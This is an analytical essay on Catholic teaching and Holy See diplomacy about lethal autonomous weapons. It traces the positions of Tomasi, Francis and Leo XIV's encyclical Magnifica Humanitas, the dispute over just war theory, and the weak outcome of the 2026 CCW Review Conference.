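*Phronesis* is what Thomas Aquinas and the Latin tradition call prudence, so Francis was appealing to the same virtue Tomasi invoked in 2015 to argue that machines should not make lethal decisions.

This does not show that Francis borrowed from Tomasi. He used the Greek word, and his paragraph on choice and decision has no footnote. His notes elsewhere in the address cite his own texts, Paul VI, the philosopher Arnold Gehlen and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, but the notes to his discussion of AI and weapons mention neither Tomasi nor Aquinas. The arguments also differ, since Tomasi was concerned with the skill needed to apply a general rule to an unforeseen case, and Francis with people losing the power to make decisions about their own lives. Catholic seminaries teach Aquinas's account of the virtues, so two churchmen could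 easily have used this one independently. If an adviser supplied the passage, Benanti is a more likely source than Tomasi, but that is only a guess.

### *Magnifica Humanitas* on AI and weapons

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. When he presented it in person ten days later, he said he had listened to scientists, engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers. He added that "very troubling voices" had told him of increasingly autonomous weapons that practically nobody could govern (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

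Leo's main rule on these weapons is in no. 198, which the US bishops' conference quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). He writes that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may hand "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" over to AI systems. This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that such systems only calculate, however good their results.

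The rule therefore does not depend on how well a weapon performs. Taken strictly, it would bar even the robot that Arkin hoped for, although more civilians would die without it, a consequence Tomasi had not discussed. Someone who cares most about the civilians will find that hard to accept, since civilians gain nothing from being killed by someone with a conscience. The word "irreversible" also extends the rule beyond killing, so it could cover a system that decided by itself to destroy a dam.

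Leo's wording resembles Francis's statement in his World Day of Peace message for 2024 that this capacity "cannot be reduced to programming a machine". The shared phrase is too short to prove that Leo's drafters had that line in mind. If they did, they kept words that Francis had added and Tomasi never used.

Leo also writes in no. 198 that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. The Geneva mission made a similar point in 2015, drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, but the image of the face is common in Christian writing, so the similarity doesn't prove a link. Both claims are open to the objection that bomber crews don't see faces either.

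The bishops summarise what Leo asks for in no. 200:

- A clear chain of responsibility must lead to a human person.
- Lethal force must remain under self-aware, responsible human control.
- Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

In no. 199 Leo says that "a generic type of ethics" is not enough and asks for concrete criteria. One is that target selection must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. Since he has already barred machines from making lethal decisions, this criterion makes most sense if it applies to software that helps a human choose targets. Leo thus restricts military AI without rejecting all of it.

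That also helps to explain Leo's call to "disarm" AI, which applies to more than weapons. He wants AI "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". In his speech he included algorithms that use prejudiced data to block people's access to healthcare, employment and security, so a hospital's software could also need disarming in this sense. He compared disarming AI with the Church's work for nuclear disarmament, but also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone.

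Maryann Cusimano Love, in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), connects "disarming" with Leo's warning about power concentrated in a few technology elites. She quotes him as saying that technology "is never neutral", since the people who design, fund and govern it leave their mark on it. Francis had told the G7 that no innovation is neutral and that technology always involves an arrangement of power. This criticism of technological power explains "disarming" better than anything Tomasi said about weapons.

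Tomasi did once speak of "disarming", in 2014, when discussing the Islamic State's violence against minorities in northern Iraq. He said that when all other means have failed, the international community must act to save people, and that this "can include disarming the aggressor" (quoted in Winright, 2026, *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*). He meant stopping an armed group, by force if necessary, whereas Leo was talking about changing the purposes that AI serves.

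### Is just war theory "outdated"?

The encyclical's most disputed sentence, in no. 192, does not mention AI. Leo writes that just war theory, "all too often" used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated". He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

Leo does mention AI earlier in the paragraph, though not as a weapon. In the text reprinted by CCJR (2026), he says that algorithms that reward conflict can magnify resentment and spread propaganda. Disinformation, fear and a friend-or-foe mentality then prepare people to accept war, and violence comes to seem necessary or even "sanitized".

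In 2015 Tomasi also complained that people misused just war theory, but he concluded only that passing its tests could not settle whether autonomous weapons were acceptable. The theory therefore remains one test among others, and his comment on northern Iraq relies on one of its criteria, last resort. Francis is a closer source for Leo's verdict. Winright connects the word "reaffirm" in Leo's sentence with no. 258 of *Fratelli Tutti*. Winright (2024) also reports, in *Catholic Social Teaching on War and Peace*, that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, said in 2024 that the concept was under review.

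Press reports disagreed about what Leo's encyclical meant for just war theory. Arab News' *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic ‘permission slip’ for conflicts* called it a disavowal of the doctrine. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo calls just war theory 'outdated' in new encyclical* described it as a suggestion that Catholics move past their reliance on the theory, and National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* described it as a call to re-examine the theory. The dispute mattered more because the United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both invoked just war theory in reply to Leo's criticism of those who "launch bombs".

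Winright, a Catholic moral theologian who thinks force is sometimes justified, objects that misuse of just war theory does not refute it. He quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who said of violations in the Second World War that the Ten Commandments remain binding even though people break them. On this view, the remedy for bad appeals to the theory is to teach it better and apply it more strictly.

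Murray's comparison is a good answer to the complaint about misuse, but it does not address another reason Leo later gave journalists, that the theory comes from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons or humanity's capacity for destruction. A defender of the theory can reply that it already covers destructive weapons, because it requires the harm of a war to be proportionate to the good it achieves. Francis made this kind of judgement when he wrote that the risks of war will probably always exceed its benefits. If he was right, the theory would condemn nearly every modern war, but that would not make it obsolete.

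Another objection is that without the language of just war, popes cannot say when force is legitimate. *Just War and Judgment in Fratelli Tutti* (2024) raises this objection to the papal habit of rejecting the word "war", and argues that popes have struggled to speak clearly about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In an example from Winright's article, Francis said that it is licit to stop an unjust aggressor, then added that he did not say "bomb, make war". A government under attack would need to know what other means it may use.

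Leo's defenders reply that he has kept the substance of just war theory. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the encyclical's launch, says that the document "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory and places it among wider criteria for building peace. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg points out that Leo uses the theory's criteria himself when he tells armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Winright adds that Leo also appeals to last resort and proportionality. The Catechism still lists the conditions for legitimate defence and identifies them with "the 'just war' doctrine". Winright concludes that Leo has not made Catholics pacifists, and places him closer to people who oppose war in principle but accept limited force to defend the vulnerable.

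These replies show that Leo still accepts many of the theory's criteria, which makes "outdated" a puzzling word for them. The most charitable reading is that he was rejecting the theory as a ready-made permission for war while keeping its limits on force. The encyclical's argument about autonomous weapons needs a reading like this, because in no. 197 Leo objects that weapons less subject to human control conflict with the principle of last resort. If he had discarded the whole theory, he would have needed another basis for that objection, but his ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines would be unaffected because it depends on what moral judgement requires, not on whether the war is just.

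## What the Holy See asks states to prohibit

Tomasi proposed two versions of a ban in April 2015, both in the text that Vatican Radio printed. One covered lethal robots that escape effective human control, and the other covered lethal robots with "the possibility of loss" of that control. The second version is broader. It would cover almost any complicated weapon, even one still under its operator's control, because the operator might someday lose that control.

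### From a ban to a moratorium

Within a year the Geneva mission stopped using either version. The German chairman asked governments for their views before the April 2016 experts' meeting, and Wareham lists the Holy See, Canada, France, Japan and Switzerland as the only five that sent papers. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič presented the Holy See's working paper as a set of arguments for prohibiting "the development and use" of LAWS, without Tomasi's condition about control. In the address, which Vatican Radio published, his main argument was about timing, since states had usually restricted weapons such as landmines, cluster munitions and chemical arms only after human tragedies. Prevention still looked possible in 2016 because governments at the meeting generally agreed that LAWS did not exist yet. Fourteen states, including the Holy See, wanted a pre-emptive ban.

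The new demand was simpler, but its scope now depended on the disputed definition of LAWS. Jurkovič gave some idea of what he meant at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference that December, when he objected to "the absence of meaningful human involvement in selecting and attacking targets" and said that "prevention and prohibition are the best option" (Vatican Radio, 2016). He said the least the CCW could do was set up a formal group of governmental experts, which the conference was about to do. In November 2018 he was still asking for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit the weapons, according to Catholic News Agency.

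The experts had still not started negotiations when the Sixth Review Conference met in December 2021. The Holy See submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). Monsignor John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, told the conference that the Holy See wanted negotiations on a binding instrument and, in the meantime, a moratorium on developing and using LAWS.

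Putzer also asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision". According to Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, Putzer explained that adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and compliance with humanitarian law. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point for research, development and use, even where no specific law applies. Consistent supervision means a weapon is never able to contradict the main purpose or result a human authority has prescribed.

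Only the explanation of "consistent" gives an engineer much to test. It is similar to, but less strict than, Tomasi's 2015 demand for assurance that a robot will never do anything its user has forbidden. For example, a weapon that destroyed the right bridge by a forbidden route would break Tomasi's rule but might satisfy Putzer's.

Putzer also proposed an international organisation for AI to help all states join in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. That wording closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, supported such an organisation at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2023. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) quotes him using Putzer's three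 adjectives and reports that he asked for a pause on LAWS long enough to negotiate an agreement.

### Diplomats begin to cite the pope

In his December 2016 speech, Jurkovič quoted Francis on the "globalization of indifference" towards victims of war, but cited no pope on autonomous weapons. By March 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero could cite Francis on the subject. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that he quoted the pope's message for that year's World Day of Peace before asking the experts to give priority to prohibiting and regulating these weapons.

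Balestrero relied on the pope much more heavily on 26 August. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, Balestrero (2024) began his argument with Francis's call to the G7 ten weeks earlier to "ultimately ban" the use of LAWS. He later quoted Francis's distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision, and three of the statement's five footnotes cite the G7 address. Tomasi had no papal text to cite, but Balestrero could present the same opposition as the pope's own request. Doing so shows governments how much the Holy See cares about the issue, but it gives a non-Catholic government no additional reason to agree.

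He demanded a "solid legally binding instrument" and an immediate moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. He also supported the chairman's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with humanitarian law, and to set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly". Under that plan, states could restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them, an option Francis had not mentioned to the G7.

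In the second half of 2024, the Holy See's mission in New York backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) "that function without human control or oversight", and urged states not to develop such weapons in the meantime. On 22 May 2025, the Holy See (2025) said it "strongly supports" a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, but left out the words about human control or oversight. Without them, the ban appears to cover all LAWS rather than only those that nobody controls, though a drafter may simply have shortened the sentence.

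In February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho renewed the call for an immediate moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva. He complained that years of stalemate had left the Conference without a reason to exist. Crux (2026) contrasted his appeal with a January memo in which the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning.

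### The 2026 appeal and working paper

On 30 October 2026, seventeen days before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Leo XIV encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He said decisions about human life and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He recalled Francis's words to the G7 and rejected proposals to give AI systems legal personhood, because people harmed by these systems would then have to confront "a faceless entity". This objection extends Tomasi's worry about evading responsibility to AI in general.

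The Holy See's working paper for the conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, is dated 19 November. Its central demand, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, with "a clear and specific prohibition" on systems "that target human beings" and on any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". The Holy See also warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

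According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the moratorium would apply while states negotiate a treaty that would permanently ban the two named classes and regulate the rest. The Holy See also renewed its 2021 proposal for an AI organisation. The paper does not address the dispute over just war theory, although Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia the same week that Leo considers the theory outdated.

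Most of the moral argument comes from *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the Holy See adds one premise that Leo left unstated, that machines "can make only calculations" (quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). This makes the argument clearer, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a sufficiently good calculation could amount to judgement.

Two phrases in the paper recall older Geneva statements. The Holy See's claim that autonomous weaponry has "profoundly altered the nature of warfare" echoes Tomasi's 2014 warning, and its reference to "even more inhumane conduct" matches Jurkovič's 2018 version of that warning. The resemblance is looser than Francis's borrowing in 2020, but finding both phrases in one paper suggests that someone at the mission still had the old speeches to hand.

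The prohibition on targeting people, by contrast, does not come from Tomasi's 2015 test. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line". Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit writing on the committee's blog, proposed banning systems that are designed to target people or have unpredictable effects, and strictly regulating the others. The Holy See's two-level proposal looks much more like Owuamanam's than like anything Tomasi asked for.

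### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects. A large majority of states cannot force a vote and has to keep weakening its proposal until the last opponent accepts it, and that opponent has little reason to accept early.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the November 2026 conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

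By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal. The Holy See's working paper is dated the same day, so it probably had little effect on the text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

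States therefore agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week, but he attributes the last refusals to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The Holy See got neither the moratorium nor the prohibition it sought. A binding protocol is still possible in theory, but any state can block that too.

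In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can pass a resolution. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 a year later, according to Owuamanam. These resolutions are not binding, but supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Wareham recounts that Canada did this for landmines after a weak CCW result in 1996, and Norway did it for cluster munitions after another failure in 2006. The Holy See joined both resulting treaties, but Russia and the United States joined neither.

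### Three weapons

The Holy See's demands sound alike, but they would prohibit different weapons. A warship's anti-missile gun, once the crew switches it to automatic, fires at anything whose speed and course resemble an incoming missile's. A radar-hunting drone circles an area for hours and dives onto any transmitter whose signal matches a stored one. Targeting software ranks people as suspected fighters, an officer approves each name within seconds, and an aircraft carries out the strike.

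| | Tomasi, 2015 | Francis to the G7, 2024 | Holy See paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-missile gun | Allowed if the crew keeps effective control | Banned only if it counts as a LAWS | Suspended if it counts as a LAWS; banned where accidental casualties are likely |
| Radar-hunting drone | Banned if nobody can call it back | Banned as a LAWS | Suspended; banned if casualties are likely and count as "accidental" |
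| Targeting software | Depends on whether a few seconds allow effective control | No clear answer | Probably outside the ban |

Under Tomasi's test, a warship's anti-missile gun is acceptable if effective control means deciding when to switch it on and checking that the surroundings are clear. It may fail the test if the crew must be able to stop each burst, because missiles arrive too quickly for that. Francis's rule against machines choosing to kill people does not seem to cover the gun, because a missile has nobody aboard. But he also wanted a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and the Red Cross's broad definition of these includes the gun. Under that definition, the 2026 moratorium would require navies to switch off a defence that protects their crews, which the Holy See probably doesn't intend. Whether the permanent prohibition applied would depend on where the ship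 is, because accidental casualties are unlikely in an empty ocean but not under a busy flight path. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target.

The Holy See's demands overlap most clearly on a drone that cannot be recalled. Tomasi's test prohibits it because it is lethal and beyond its operator's control after launch, however reliably it finds radars. It also fits the usual definition of a LAWS, so Francis's ban and the 2026 moratorium cover it. The permanent prohibition is less certain to apply. The drone targets a transmitter, but the radar may have a crew, and "accidental" does not clearly describe deaths that the attacker expected. If the word covers every foreseeable death, the Holy See is asking for more than humanitarian law requires, since the proportionality rule permits some expected civilian harm. If it covers only mistakes,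 the drone may lawfully kill the crew. On either reading, the permanent ban would not cover an attack on an unstaffed radar with nobody nearby.

Targeting software is the only one of the three built to find people, but it is also the most likely to escape prohibition. A human approves each strike, so on most definitions it is not a LAWS. Tomasi's test applies to it only if the software, the officer and the aircraft count as one lethal system. The answer then depends on whether the officer can exercise effective control in a few seconds. Francis would ask whether the officer makes a decision or merely passes on the machine's choice. Neither Tomasi nor Francis set a minimum time or said what the officer must know.

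In 2026 the Holy See warned that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken independent human judgement even under formal oversight, according to PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). But the prohibition quoted from the paper applies only to LAWS. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what a LAWS treaty would do about algorithmic warfare. A treaty that copied the Holy See's formula would leave much of algorithmic warfare unrestricted, unless states also agreed that a hurried approval does not count as human control.

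### Is "human control" too vague?

Critics can point out that the Holy See has added adjectives to describe human control but few criteria for judging it. In 2015 control had to be "effective", in 2021 supervision had to be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent", and in 2026 control had to be "effective, self-aware and responsible". A commander cannot learn from these words how long before an attack a person may make the decision, or how much that person must know.

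Supporters of a ban have admitted that the human control they want is hard to define. Wareham reports that Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, said in 2016 that "meaningful human control" offered an approach but did not answer the technological, legal and moral requirements. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the chairman proposed "appropriate human involvement" as a compromise, which is no clearer. Eight years later Balestrero welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in a draft, but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of them.

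A vague legal rule can still work. Proportionality is vague too, and armies have to apply it. A treaty could also limit how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against which objects, and require that an operator be able to recall it. Such limits would settle most of the doubts about the gun and the drone. The 2026 ban on targeting people has a similar advantage, because a lawyer can often establish what a weapon is meant to hit without first defining control.

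Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that human oversight must cover a system's whole life cycle, not just the moment of attack. This makes sense for the ship's gun, because people make the important judgements when they design it, test it and decide where to switch it on. But it also creates a loophole, because a government could describe careful design as its human control and then leave the killing to the machine.

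### Would a ban bind only those who comply?

Albert wants democracies to be ready to use military AI responsibly, and a ban that their enemies ignored would make that harder. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) answers that treaties have successfully banned or restricted biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and that states prohibited blinding lasers before they were widely used. Owuamanam adds the much older ban on poison.

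These precedents show that states sometimes give up weapons, but autonomous weapons are harder to ban. A blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that a pilot can also fly, so an inspector could not tell from outside whether a drone has it. It is also late for a preventive ban. Owuamanam cites a report that a drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a human authorising the strike, and counts more than 65 armed groups with some drone capability. States also leave treaties when a threat grows. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

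None of this refutes Leo's moral claim. If nobody may entrust a lethal decision to a machine, that remains true when an enemy does it, just as an enemy's use of poison does not permit poison in return. But governments will still ask what they would lose by signing, and that depends heavily on which demand they accept. A moratorium on all weapons that select their own targets could take away ships' defences against missiles. The narrower ban on targeting people would leave most of those defences in place. Under that ban, an army facing drones that hunt soldiers could still jam them or shoot them down automatically, but it could not use such drones itself.
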